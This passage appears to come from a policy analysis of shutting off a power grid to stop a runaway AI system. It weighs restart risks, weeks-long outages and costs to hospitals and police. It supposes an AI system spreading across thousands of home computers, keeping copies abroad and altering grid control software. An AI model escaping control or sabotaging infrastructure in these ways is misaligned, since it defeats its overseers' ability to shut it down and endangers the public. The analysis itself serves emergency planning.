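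### A damaged grid and a switched-off one

The worst estimates assume that an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or an attack has destroyed equipment. A government that cut the power would still have its transformers and generators. Jehn and colleagues report that operators with enough warning of a solar storm could protect the grid by turning it off and restarting it afterward, because a grid that is off is much less likely to be damaged.

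A deliberate cut would resemble these scenarios only if the government kept the power off for weeks, the cut covered the whole country, or the restart failed.

Keeping the power off for weeks is the most likely of the three in an AI emergency, because officials might refuse to restore electricity until they were sure the system was gone. It would rarely be the best choice, because once the data centers' diesel had run out, a longer cut would mostly harm people. Officials could instead guard the data centers, keep them disconnected and restore power to the neighborhoods. The exception would be a system spread through thousands of ordinary computers in homes and offices, which would restart when the power returned. Even then, a weeks-long outage wouldn't remove the system from those computers, and someone would still have to erase or replace them.

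An intact grid would also become harder to restart the longer it stayed off. Substation batteries might go flat, thieves steal copper, water freeze in power plants, and crews leave to look after their families.

An AI system running in many parts of the country would very probably have copies abroad too. Cutting power nationwide would then disable the government's own hospitals, police and computer experts while the system kept running in other countries, which would plainly fail Vermeer's test. A national cut would also leave no live neighboring grid to make a restart easier, and no unaffected regions to send food and fuel.

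Any cut that left the high-voltage network without power would risk a failed restart. The risk would be greatest if the AI system had damaged equipment or altered the control software. Jehn and colleagues note that Ukraine could return to manual control after Russian cyberattacks, and that newer grids are less likely to have this option. Keeping the high-voltage lines energized and disconnecting only the local feeders would avoid most of the danger. If a government couldn't do this, a cut meant to last one day might last for weeks.
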